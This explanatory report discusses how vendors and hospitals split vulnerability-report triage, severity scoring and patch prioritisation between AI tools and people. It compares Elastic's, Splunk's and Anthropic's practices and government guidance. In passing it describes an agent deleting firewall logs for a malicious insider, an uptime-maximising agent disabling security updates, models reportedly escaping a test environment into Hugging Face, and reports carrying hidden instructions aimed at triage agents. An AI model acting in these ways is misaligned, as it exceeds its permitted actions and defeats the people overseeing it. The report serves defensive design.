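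Teams sometimes want to answer the third question with a second language model that checks the first, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the sorting tool wrongly refuses 5% of reports, and the checking model misses 20% of the wrong refusals that Tarn's staff plant as a test. If the models failed independently, 1% of all reports would be wrongly refused and get past the check. But if the checking model misses 60% of the sorting tool's own mistakes, 3% would. Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" divides the miss rate on the tool's own mistakes by the miss rate on the planted ones, which here gives 60/20 = 3. A ratio of 1 means that the models fail independently.

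Ghanem expects the ratio to be above 1 for models with a common origin. Studies of pairs of models suggest the same, but he treats the claim as a hypothesis for security work as a whole. Buying the second model from another supplier may not solve the problem, because suppliers train on much of the same public code.

Ghanem also asks whether an adversary can shape the information the tool works from, which is possible for every decision about an incoming report.

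### Four arrangements

"Human in the loop" is too vague to use as an instruction, and it is clearer to state who does what and when. Ghanem uses the phrase for a person who approves each action, while *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses it for AI agents that work alone and involve an analyst only in exceptional cases.

In the *advice* arrangement, a person makes the decision using information from the tool. She should form her own view before she looks at the tool's answer. Advice suits decisions that evidence cannot settle or that depend on unrecorded knowledge. It takes more of her time than the other arrangements.

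Under *approval*, the tool prepares a complete proposal and nothing happens until a person accepts it. This saves the person from preparing the proposal and can keep mistakes inside the team. But approval is worth little if the person lacks the time or evidence to find a mistake, as Adeyemi's six minutes per draft showed. Ghanem argues that at high volume, people catch fewer mistakes by approving every action than by checking a sample of actions that the tool takes within tight limits. He infers this from research on complacency and does not report a trial comparing the two.

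Under *later review*, the tool acts at once and a person examines the result soon afterwards. Nobody outside the organisation has to wait for the review, and the reviewer may already see the decision's effects. This works if a mistake does no serious harm before the review. If an analyst at Tarn checks the day's merged reports every evening, a wrong merge lasts at most a day.

Under *owned rules*, a named person decides in advance which cases the tool may act on and what it may do, and all other cases go to a person. This suits decisions that are too frequent or too urgent for a person to approve each one.

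The tool also has to be unable to break the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes an agent that installs patches and has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Instructions alone are therefore not enough. If Tarn's tool may refuse only certain reports, the mail system should block any other refusal it tries to send.

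Tarn can start by assigning decisions that evidence cannot settle, or that often depend on knowledge the tool lacks, to a person who decides with advice. Of the rest, approval suits decisions that are hard to undo and reach many people, if there is time for a real check. Later review suits decisions that staff can easily reverse. Owned rules suit frequent decisions with a condition that someone can write down and test, and emergencies in which the action is reversible. If a decision is urgent and nobody can write a safe rule for it, a person has to make it as quickly as possible.

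### The decisions at Tarn and the hospital

The last three rows of the table are the hospital's decisions. The others are Tarn's.

| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Who outside feels it? | Is there evidence to check it? | Does it need knowledge the tool lacks? | How long can it wait? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge a report into an open case | Yes, if Tarn keeps both texts | The finder, slightly | Yes, the code and both reports | Seldom | Days | Later review |
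| Refuse an exact repeat of a fixed flaw | Yes, if the finder appeals | The finder | Yes, the earlier report and fix | Seldom | Days | Owned rules |
| Refuse any other report | Only if someone notices | The finder, perhaps every customer | Partly, a test server | Often | Days | Advice |
| Call an engineer to an urgent report | Yes | Nobody | Yes, within an hour or so | Seldom | Minutes | Later review |
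| Set the severity score | Easily before publication, poorly after | Operators who sort by score | Mostly | Sometimes | Until the advisory | Approval |
| State whether attackers are using the flaw | No | Every operator | Sometimes | Often | Hours | Advice |
| Name the affected versions | Poorly, once customers have read the list | Every customer | Yes, a test of each version | Sometimes | Until the advisory | Approval |
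| Choose the publication date | No | Customers, the finder, attackers | No | Yes | Days or weeks | Advice |
| Answer a question that the advisory covers | Usually, with a second message | One customer | Yes, the advisory | No | Hours | Owned rules |
| Advise a customer on its own situation | Only if the customer has not acted yet | One customer | Partly | Often | Hours | Advice |
| Defer an update | Yes, until attackers get in | Patients and other clinics | Partly | Sometimes | Until the next round of updates | Owned rules |
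| Accept a risk for good | Yes, until attackers get in | Patients and other clinics | No | Yes | Weeks | Advice |
| Disconnect a server during an attack | Yes, within an hour | Clinics waiting for scans | Partly, traffic logs | Sometimes | Minutes | Owned rules |

Another vendor could reasonably rate some of these differently. A vendor with three customers, for example, may not need a rule for answering their questions. Ghanem lets the person accountable for the system set the thresholds for "high" and "low", and asks that person only to record them.

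### Merging and refusing

Merging a report and refusing it as a duplicate have separate rows because their consequences differ, even though they look alike on the screen and both start with the tool finding an older report that resembles the new one. If Tarn merges Kobler's report into an open case, an engineer is already working on the flaw and will probably see her text. If Tarn refuses it as a repeat of a flaw fixed last year, work stops, so the rule for exact repeats has to be narrow. Kobler had tested version 4.6, which came out after last year's fix, so a rule that requires the same affected version would have sent her report to a person.

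Ghanem would let a tool remove duplicate security alerts with full autonomy, but only where an adversary has little influence over the input. Tarn receives its reports from strangers, so by the same test, merging duplicate reports belongs one level of autonomy lower, with people checking a sample afterwards.

For other refusals, a test can confirm a flaw more easily than it can rule one out. If an engineer follows Kobler's steps and the server returns files, the flaw exists. If nothing happens, the report may be false, or the engineer may have used the wrong settings. A tool can list what she has not tried, but a person has to decide when to stop testing.

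### Why dropping a report needs as much care as escalating it

When a tool wrongly drops a report, nobody further along the process receives it, so nobody can notice the mistake. Teams worry about false alarms because they wake people up, but the engineer who responds to one knows within the hour that the tool was wrong.

Suppose Tarn's tool passes twenty of the day's eighty reports to engineers and drops sixty. The engineers find that five of the twenty are worthless, so Tarn can measure that 25% error rate and will want to reduce it. If three of the sixty dropped reports were genuine, Tarn won't know unless someone reads them. A manager who adjusts the tool in response to the engineers' complaints will make it stricter, and it will probably drop more genuine reports. If an analyst reads ten of the sixty each day, chosen at random, she can expect to find a genuine one about every two days.

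The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a scenario with a similar risk in guidance published on 27 May. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks, uses AI to sort its alerts, and over time the organisation comes to trust the system to suppress false ones. The scenario does not include anyone checking the suppressed alerts. Without those checks, the organisation cannot tell whether the system is also discarding alerts about real attacks.

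The hospital also drops items, often without anyone deciding to. Ghanem allows full autonomy for ranking alerts, with audits of the ranking, because ranking changes nothing in the organisation's systems. But if staff can install fifty updates a month and the queue holds two hundred, a tool that ranks an update 150th has decided to defer it. A longer queue makes this more likely. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that searching for flaws with AI can reduce security if a team has no process for prioritising and fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

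Deferral can still follow rules that the hospital owns, such as its SSVC decision tree. The rules should set an end date for every deferral and require an early review if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue. People also need to set an AI agent's goal carefully, as the six agencies warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

A deferral is an accepted risk if it has no end date or, in effect, if staff have renewed it five times. Accepting a risk means deciding what harm the hospital is willing to bear, which nobody can determine from a log or test. Ghanem lists it among the decisions that always stay with people, along with changing the limits on what a tool may do and switching off a safeguard. For the laboratory server, a tool can show that the network is closed and estimate the chance of an attack, but the person responsible for the laboratory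 has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Exploitation, versions, dates and emergencies

Tarn can do harm if it misstates whether attackers are using a flaw. A false alarm makes customers interrupt their work and take the next warning less seriously, while a false reassurance leads the hospital to wait. A drafting tool can easily write "no known exploitation" both when Tarn has looked for attacks and found none and when it hasn't looked. The best evidence may also be something a customer told Tarn in confidence, which should not go into the tool, so only a person can take it into account.

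Affected versions are easier to decide because Tarn can test them, so the table lists approval for this decision. The danger is in the versions the list leaves out. A customer running version 3.9 may read "4.0 to 4.6" as meaning that 3.9 is safe, when Tarn just didn't test it because it no longer supports it. The engineer who approves the list should therefore check it against every version still in use and mark the ones nobody tested.

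No test can show which publication date is right, so Tarn has to weigh Kobler's patience, the state of the fix and the risk that someone else finds the flaw first. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) argues that many supposedly autonomous security systems still rely on people, and gives a similar example in which an AI system finds a critical flaw and a human may need to decide how to disclose it responsibly. The tool can still list the facts, including any tests the fix has not passed.

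During an attack, the hospital may have only minutes to disconnect a server, and doing so will immediately affect the clinics waiting for scans. Ghanem would let a tool isolate a live machine by itself only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise a person should approve the step. The hospital should therefore practise reconnecting the server before it adopts a rule allowing automatic disconnection, and the rule should name the machines that the tool must never disconnect.

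### How this compares with official guidance

The official 2026 guidance on AI agents uses similar criteria. The six agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Their examples of steps that need a person are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. These are actions on an organisation's own systems, so Tarn has to work out for itself what the advice means for refusals and advisories.

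The Australian guidance of 27 May addresses particular rows of the table more directly. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using AI to help prioritise patches, based on severity, available exploits, threat intelligence and the effect an attack would have on operations. It also suggests letting AI draft incident updates for executives and having responders check them for accuracy before sending them, which corresponds to approval. It says autonomous actions must be narrow, preapproved and reversible, and it asks for human approval of actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system. Disconnecting the hospital's server meets the conditions for autonomous action but is also the kind of action that needs approval, so the guidance does not settle who should decide in that row.

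The six agencies are stricter than the table in one respect, as they recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If Tarn regards the loss of a genuine report as a high risk, it should not let an agent refuse any report, even an exact repeat. It could use a conventional program to match reports instead, since the agencies' recommendation concerns systems that use an AI model to plan and act on their own.

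In September, the NCSC set out a way to estimate the risk of a defensive action and found that the lowest-risk candidates for automation often advise a person without changing the system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, said more research was needed on how to prove that an action is low-risk. One of his examples was showing that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. The hospital would need to know every route before a tool closed any of them.

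*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, similarly concludes that the evidence does not yet justify fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. The survey is about alerts, so it applies only indirectly to a vendor's reports.

Both international and national advice favour extending a tool's freedom gradually. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every step of an agent's longer tasks, and organisations can relax approval as the agent proves reliable. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding only as confidence and safeguards mature. Tarn could apply this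 to merging, where each evening's review adds to the tool's record. A year without complaints would prove little about refusals, so Tarn should widen that rule only if its staff have read enough refused reports to know how often the tool was wrong.

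## Checking incoming vulnerability reports

Joel Adeyemi had about six minutes to determine whether the flaw Ines Kobler reported was real, new and in scope, and whether Tarn could reproduce it.

Many reports that wrongly claim a vulnerability accurately describe behaviour the vendor intended. TarnDrop lets outsiders download files through a link without a password because customers want that. But Kobler did find a vulnerability, because her altered link reaches files outside the shared folder.

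A flaw is new if nobody has reported the same fault in the code. Two reports can describe the same symptom but have different causes, so the analyst has to compare causes rather than wording. A report is in scope if it concerns a product the vendor supports and a kind of flaw its programme accepts. An out-of-scope report can still reveal a flaw in a supported version. Tarn no longer supports version 3.9, but a flaw found there may also exist in 4.6 if the two share the code.

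To reproduce a flaw, the analyst follows the reported steps on a clean copy of the product. This is usually the slowest part of checking a report. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide that two open-source foundations published in May, says developers need one to eight hours to evaluate a report. It therefore makes sense to start with quick checks. Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is building a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist.

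### More reports than people can check

The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, started paying for valid vulnerability reports in April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, told The Stack that this "bug bounty" had turned up about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for over $100,000. The payments stopped on 31 January 2026. Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the aim was to reduce "terror reporting" (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). The project also left HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, and took reports on GitHub instead. The move turned out to be a mistake, according to a later post on the blog (*curl security moves again*, 2026), and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

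Reports kept coming after the payments ended. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summarises a later post in which Stenberg reported that the volume had doubled again, that nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance, and that about 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. He considered the quality high by then. Ending the payments may have put off careless reporters, but AI models also improved during those months, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made. Either way, a project with that confirmation rate still has to check the roughly 85% of reports that it does not confirm.

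On 1 October, Google suspended the part of its open-source reward programme that covers vulnerabilities in its own products. It had warned in March about reports of hallucinated and trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, the company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain and is still working through product reports that arrived before the pause. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). In the meantime, some finders can use Google Cloud's reward programme, which may still accept flaws in certain open-source code, according to Tom's Hardware's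 *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

The Internet Bug Bounty, another reward programme, had already paused new reports for similar reasons, according to SecurityWeek. Google kept its Android and Chrome programmes open. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, it now prefers a short report with a reproducer, which is a file or script that triggers the flaw. Aniszczyk and colleagues ask for a demonstration and also want a proposed fix, test cases, and a statement of how the finder used AI. These requirements move work from the vendor to the sender. A working reproducer saves an analyst hours, but she still has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw or is intended.

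The CVE Program (2026) heard similar complaints at an online forum on 30 July, for which more than 700 people had registered. Participants said the main bottleneck was validating, prioritising and deduplicating reports. Several said that obviously bad AI reports were disappearing and that incorrect ones now looked professional, so analysts can no longer rely on poor writing to dismiss a report. Automation had brought limited relief, least of all to open-source maintainers. The organisers called their poll a beta test, and people overwhelmed by reports were probably more likely to attend, so the evidence is more useful for understanding the problems than for estimating how common they are.

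Some participants thought using AI to assess AI reports was becoming inevitable. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned at the same forum that models doing triage can misclassify findings, fail without clear warning, or be manipulated.

### How Elastic's system works

Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, received more than 1,390 vulnerability reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. That is about eleven per working day. Elastic estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so a day's reports would take between five and eleven hours. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, published in August, explains what the company built to cope.

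Reports first pass through HackerOne's own AI checks. According to HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, these checks compare a report with the programme's rules and with earlier reports, try to reproduce some kinds of flaw, and recommend an outcome, which needs a person's approval. Elastic's system takes only the reports that these checks mark for validation.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then analyses the report in eight stages without running any code. The table's last column shows what a correct analysis of Kobler's report would contain.

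| Stage | What the model works out | Kobler's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | What the researcher claims, and about which version | Anyone can read files outside the shared folder in 4.6, and perhaps run programs |
| 2. Validity | Whether this is a flaw or intended behaviour | Public links are intended, reaching other folders is not |
| 3. Realistic exploitability | Who would attack, what access they already have, what they would gain | A stranger without an account gains private files |
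| 4. Applicability | Whether the company still maintains the product and version | It does |
| 5. Severity | A CVSS score, worked out independently | 7.5, since nothing yet supports the claim about running programs |
| 6. Feasibility of reproduction | Whether a machine can test the claim, and with what set-up | Yes, with one server and one shared folder |
| 7. Recommendation | Reproduce, accept as theoretical, reject, or ask for more information | Reproduce |
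| 8. Self-challenge | Whether the researcher's wording swayed the analysis, and whether similar reports had the same outcome | Whether the score reflects evidence or Kobler's guess |

Elastic considers the third stage the most important. An attack that requires administrator rights may give the attacker nothing that an administrator doesn't already have. The model therefore has to name a realistic attacker before it rates a flaw as exploitable, constrained or theoretical. Elastic also found that a report's framing was the largest source of triage errors by both people and AI. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of the system adopted the report's language without checking it.

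Much of the information the system uses is in rules about Elastic's products. For example, some products send requests to other servers by design, so a report of this behaviour counts as a vulnerability only if the attacker bypasses a security control or lacks the rights to make such requests. Crashing the server with a single request counts as a bug, but flooding it with thousands is out of scope. The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each category of report, and requires stronger evidence in categories that Elastic usually rejects. Elastic says these rules and acceptance rates improved accuracy more than any other change.

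This last measure can lead the model to reject valid reports. If Elastic accepts only one in twenty reports of some kind, extra scepticism will usually be right, but it also applies to the valid report. When Elastic tested the system on its full history, the model was too sceptical about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open, and rejected valid reports of it.

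#### Second review and reproduction

Claude then reviews the analysis under a separate set of instructions. The reviewer reads the original report and gives its own severity score before it sees the first score. It challenges the description of the attacker, checks whether the first pass applied the product rules correctly, looks for wording that the first pass copied from the researcher, and compares the recommendation with past acceptance rates. It then agrees, adjusts details or disagrees. If it disagrees, the process stops and an engineer gets both opinions.

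The reviewer cannot easily catch a mistake in the rules themselves. Suppose Tarn had built such a system and written a rule that TarnDrop's links serve files without a password by design, but left out the limits of the shared folder. The first pass would reject Kobler's report, and the reviewer would confirm that the first pass had applied the rule correctly.

If the analysis recommends testing the researcher's steps, a second temporary machine sets up a fresh copy of the product and runs them. The steps come from a stranger and may be an attack on Elastic, so the part that runs them has no internet access and stops after five minutes. The whole machine shuts down within half an hour. The analysis runs on a different machine, so an attacker who breaks out of the test environment doesn't reach the report data.

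About half of reproduction attempts confirm the finding. In the rest, the researcher had often tested an old version, or the product was behaving as expected in that configuration. A failed attempt does not rule out a flaw, although Elastic says that reproduction gives a concrete yes-or-no answer. HackerOne's reproduction tool has a third result, "inconclusive", for attempts it could not complete.

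#### The person's part

The system posts its findings as an internal comment that the researcher cannot see. An engineer then decides whether to reply, open a ticket for the developers or escalate. The AI agent never holds the key to Elastic's HackerOne account, so a report with hidden instructions cannot make it send a message. Elastic writes that it isn't comfortable with an AI system closing reports by itself.

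The agent also does not learn between reports, so an attacker cannot gradually shift its standards with a series of crafted reports. Elastic plans to feed engineers' decisions back into the system so that it learns from its mistakes. That would remove some of this protection unless someone reviews the new examples first.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

A typical report costs about $2, mostly in fees for using the model. This leaves out the time of the engineer who makes the decision.

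Elastic measured the system's accuracy on old reports whose outcomes it knew. It began with a sample of 300 and adjusted the rules in five rounds. Accuracy rose from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. These results may overstate the system's accuracy, because Elastic tuned the rules on its whole history of 3,317 reports and does not say that it excluded the 764 from that tuning. The system has since gone into daily use, and Elastic has promised figures from that use once it has enough data.

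Accuracy here is the share of all reports on which the tool's decision matched the human one. Precision is the share of reports accepted by the tool that people had also accepted. Tarn would most want to know the recall, the share of valid reports that the tool accepts. Elastic does not give this figure, which depends on how many reports in the sample were valid.

To see how much it depends on that, treat every outcome as either "accept" or "reject". Let *v* be the share of valid reports and *r* the recall. The tool then correctly accepts *rv* of all reports. At a precision of 68%, there are 32 wrong acceptances for every 68 correct ones, so it wrongly accepts 0.47*rv*. It wrongly rejects *v* − *rv*. At an accuracy of 84%, the two kinds of mistake add up to 16%:

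*v* − *rv* + 0.47*rv* = 0.16, so *r* = (*v* − 0.16) / 0.53*v*

The table works this out for 300 reports. The shares in the first column are assumptions.

| Assumed share of valid reports | Valid reports | Accepted by the tool | Missed | Share caught | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 23 | 37 | 38% | 80% |
| 25% | 75 | 51 | 24 | 68% | 75% |
| 30% | 90 | 79 | 11 | 88% | 70% |

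If 20% of the reports were valid, the tool would miss more than half of the real flaws, and a program that rejected every report would score only four points lower. If 30% were valid, the same two percentages would mean the tool was fairly good. The formula allows any share between 16% and 34%, and recall goes from 0% to 100% over that range.

The agreement rate on the 764 reports is even weaker evidence of how many real flaws the tool misses. It leaves about 115 disagreements, and in principle the tool could have rejected a genuine report in all of them or in none.

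A buyer can find out more directly by running the tool on old reports that led to a fix. If Tarn has 100 of these and the tool rejects twelve, it misses about 12% of the flaws that Tarn's staff recognised. Even if it rejects none, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, because 100 is a small sample. The test also leaves out genuine flaws that staff dismissed at the time. Measuring the tool's agreement with past human decisions has a similar problem, because it counts a genuine report that both a person and the tool rejected as a success.

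### Two of Elastic's claims

Elastic argues that "accuracy affects efficiency, not safety", because a person reviews every report before any external action. This is largely true when the tool wrongly accepts a report, because an engineer looks into it, finds nothing and loses an hour.

A wrong rejection is harder to catch. Elastic wants the engineer to decide in minutes, and its system rejects roughly 70% of reports without trying to reproduce them. The engineer sees an argument against each of these reports but no test result. To find a mistake, she would have to do the work the tool is supposed to save her, and automation bias makes her less likely to do it. If the tool rejects 700 of 1,000 reports, 35 of them wrongly, and engineers notice 20 of the 35, then 15 real flaws stay open. A better tool that wrongly rejected only ten would leave at most ten open. The tool's accuracy therefore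 affects safety unless engineers catch every wrong rejection.

Elastic could cheaply check whether the reports its system rejected include any working attacks. An attempt at reproduction costs between $0.80 and $4.90, so trying to reproduce the 70% of reports that the system rejected would have cost under $5,000 for the half-year, even if all 1,390 reports had reached it. Many rejected reports contain no steps that a machine could run, and each attempt means running a stranger's instructions, but Elastic could still test a random sample.

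Elastic also claims that the agent handles most of the volume while the remaining 15%, the ambiguous and unusual cases, go straight to people. But this 15% is the share of old reports on which the agent's decision differed from the human one. With a new report, nobody knows whether the two differ until a person has decided, so the system cannot pick out those cases to send to people.

The tool can only stop when its own second review disagrees with the first pass. Elastic also gives a figure of roughly 15% for that review, but this is the share of cases in which the review caught something, such as an inflated score or a missed product rule. These need not be the cases the tool gets wrong. In a batch of 100 reports, the review might flag fifteen that an engineer would have found easy, while the tool gets fifteen others wrong because both passes agree on the same mistake. Both passes use Claude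 and the same product rules, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

### Splunk's demand for proof

Splunk, which sells software for searching and monitoring machine data, has a tool that handles negative verdicts more strictly. *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes how Nitu built it from the product's architecture, its known false positives and the team's rules for duplicates. Triaging one report used to take him two or three hours, and in his tests the tool was up to twenty times faster.

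The tool can reach a verdict only if it has the evidence that verdict requires. To call a report a duplicate, it must show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. To call a behaviour intended, it must find a match for it in the documentation, source code, configuration or a running system. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the result stays incomplete.

Like a rule limited to exact repeats, this condition would probably have sent Kobler's report to a person.

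When the conditions are met, the tool automatically posts its verdict and evidence to Splunk's internal ticket, where a person reviews the verdict and can change it. Elastic's system also posts its findings internally without prior approval, but as a comment to help an engineer who has yet to decide. Because Splunk's ticket already contains a verdict, a busy reviewer may let it stand. At both companies, people deal with the researchers. At Splunk, they also decide on bounties, review exceptions and answer for high-risk decisions.

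Nitu refuses to give an accuracy figure. When people ask him whether the tool is 99% confident, he asks whether they mean agreement with a reviewer, correct verdicts on a test set, or the model's own confidence score. He prefers to track changed verdicts, reopened cases and reports wrongly marked as duplicates. He allowed automatic posting after two months and hundreds of reviewed test runs, when the kinds of mistake he had seen earlier no longer appeared.

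He is right about the 99%, but a customer or a board still needs some number. His evidence shows that he corrected the mistakes he knew about, and he improved the tool using the same runs he then relied on. A count of how often the tool rejected a real vulnerability during those months would be better evidence than the absence of familiar errors. Reopened cases won't provide that count, because a researcher whose valid report is rejected may give up.

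### Having people check findings before the vendor sees them

Reports would make less work for vendors if someone checked them before sending. Anthropic tried this when it used the model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for flaws. It brought in six outside security firms to reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which also include findings by its other models. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

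That rate is impressive compared with the rate for reports that strangers send to curl, but it covers only a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic sends the firms the findings it considers most serious first, so the other 31,590 could contain a larger or smaller share of false ones. The rate also counts real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, so a maintainer who asks all four questions would accept fewer. Anthropic notes that the firms can be wrong too. Like Elastic's precision, the figure measures the quality of the models' findings and does not measure what they overlooked.

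The model was less accurate at rating severity than at identifying real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. A separate study by the security company Tuskira, covered in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, also found that the model rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did.

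Independent experts verified only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without review by an outside firm, and warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports. That can be reasonable, since a maintainer who knows the code may judge a finding faster than an outside firm, and would rather hear of a serious flaw immediately than wait for a tidy report.

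Reviewers could not keep up with the model. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that 21,119 of 23,019 candidates were still waiting for outside review on 22 May. Between then and November, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day while about 91 new candidates arrived. The comparison is rough because the later totals cover more models, but the backlog clearly grew. Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step.

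Checking reports doesn't fix the flaws, either. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight. Some had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed time to write fixes. If Tarn received twenty confirmed flaws a week, it would save the hours spent weeding out false ones but would still have to repair all twenty.

A finder's claim that a vulnerability is real does not replace this kind of check. Stenberg received a Mythos report on curl that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he found the word a little amusing because the AI itself had confirmed them.

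### Gold Eagle

The US government is trying to do some of this checking centrally. Its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, resulted from an executive order of 2 June and started in mid-July. The Treasury leads it and CISA helps run it. It is meant to take in reports of AI-discovered flaws, confirm that they are real, remove duplicates and help get the important ones fixed. Participation is voluntary, and CISA describes the clearinghouse as a supplement to existing ways of disclosing flaws, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

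Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure. A spokesman for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that AI and other automation analyse and rank the reports, then pass them to analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center. Jay Gazlay, who was running vulnerability management at CISA, said on 28 October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. He added that he needs "to see proof" before he tells anybody to act on a flaw, MeriTalk reported.

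When there are too many reports for analysts to read, the AI's ranking determines which ones they see. Suppose 200,000 reports arrive in a year and the AI passes 5% of them, or 10,000, to analysts. If one in a thousand of the remaining 190,000 describes a serious flaw, the AI has set aside 190 serious reports. These numbers are invented, but they show why analysts should also read some of the reports that the AI ranks low.

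Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirmed findings before maintainers saw them. She doubted that the coordination centre had the money for enough analysts, and without them reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard thought the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from nonsense. He thought it would be more useful to tell people which fixes to install.

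Lorenc's point fits the 94% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed, but it fits a public inbox less well. Anthropic sent its reviewers findings from models it ran itself, while VINCE takes reports from people with all kinds of tools and motives. A central store of unpatched flaws also attracts attackers, as Moussouris warned. Tarn might therefore prefer that Kobler write to it directly. If she sent her report to the clearinghouse, Tarn would still have to reproduce the flaw before fixing it. Tarn would also have to answer her if the clearinghouse's software had wrongly marked the report as a duplicate.

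## Scoring vulnerabilities and choosing what to fix first

Once Tarn's engineer has confirmed the flaw Ines Kobler reported, Tarn has to score it, and every customer has to decide how soon to install the fix. AI tools can help with both jobs, but each needs different facts, some of which only the customer has.

### Severity, likelihood and urgency

People who ask how bad a flaw is may mean its severity, which is what an attacker could do with it on a typical system. They may instead mean how likely somebody is to attack it soon, or how urgent it is for one organisation, which depends on where that organisation runs the product and what an attack there would damage. The TarnDrop flaw is equally severe for every customer, but far more urgent on the county hospital's internet-facing server than on the copy in the laboratory.

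| Judgement | Facts it needs | Where to find them | What a CVE description often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attack requires, what it achieves | The code, and a test | Whether the attacker needs an account or a particular setting |
| Likelihood | Known attacks, published attack code, attackers' interest | The KEV catalogue, EPSS, threat reports | Everything that happened after someone wrote it |
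| Urgency | Which machines run the product, who can reach them, what depends on them | The organisation's inventory and its staff | All of it |

Many scoring tools start from the description, the short text in a CVE record, but it contains nothing that shows how urgent a fix is. A program can look up the KEV catalogue and the daily EPSS value, so a language model doesn't need to guess the likelihood of exploitation from old text.

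Severity looks like the easy case, but one missing fact can change it. CVSS version 3.1 converts each rating into a number. If the damage stays within the part of the system that the flaw is in, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

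For TarnDrop, the exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The vulnerability affects only confidentiality, where a "high" rating scores 0.56, so the impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

Suppose Tarn's description includes the altered download link but leaves out that the attacker needs no account. If a model scores the flaw as requiring an ordinary account, it will use 0.62 for privileges required instead of 0.85. Exploitability then falls to 2.84 and the score to 6.5, which is "medium". If the hospital handles flaws scoring 7.0 or higher first, this one drops out of that queue.

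### How well language models assign CVSS ratings

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a CVSS score a model can work out from a flaw's description alone. They gave six models more than 31,000 descriptions of flaws published since 2019 and asked for the eight ratings behind a version 3.1 base score. Half of the descriptions were no longer than 271 characters. The researchers withheld the CVE numbers because the models had used them to recall the published ratings in a trial on 1,000 records.

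OpenAI's GPT-5 did best and matched 79% of the published ratings. A program that always picked the most common value would have matched 57%.

| Rating | GPT-5 | Always picking the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
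| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
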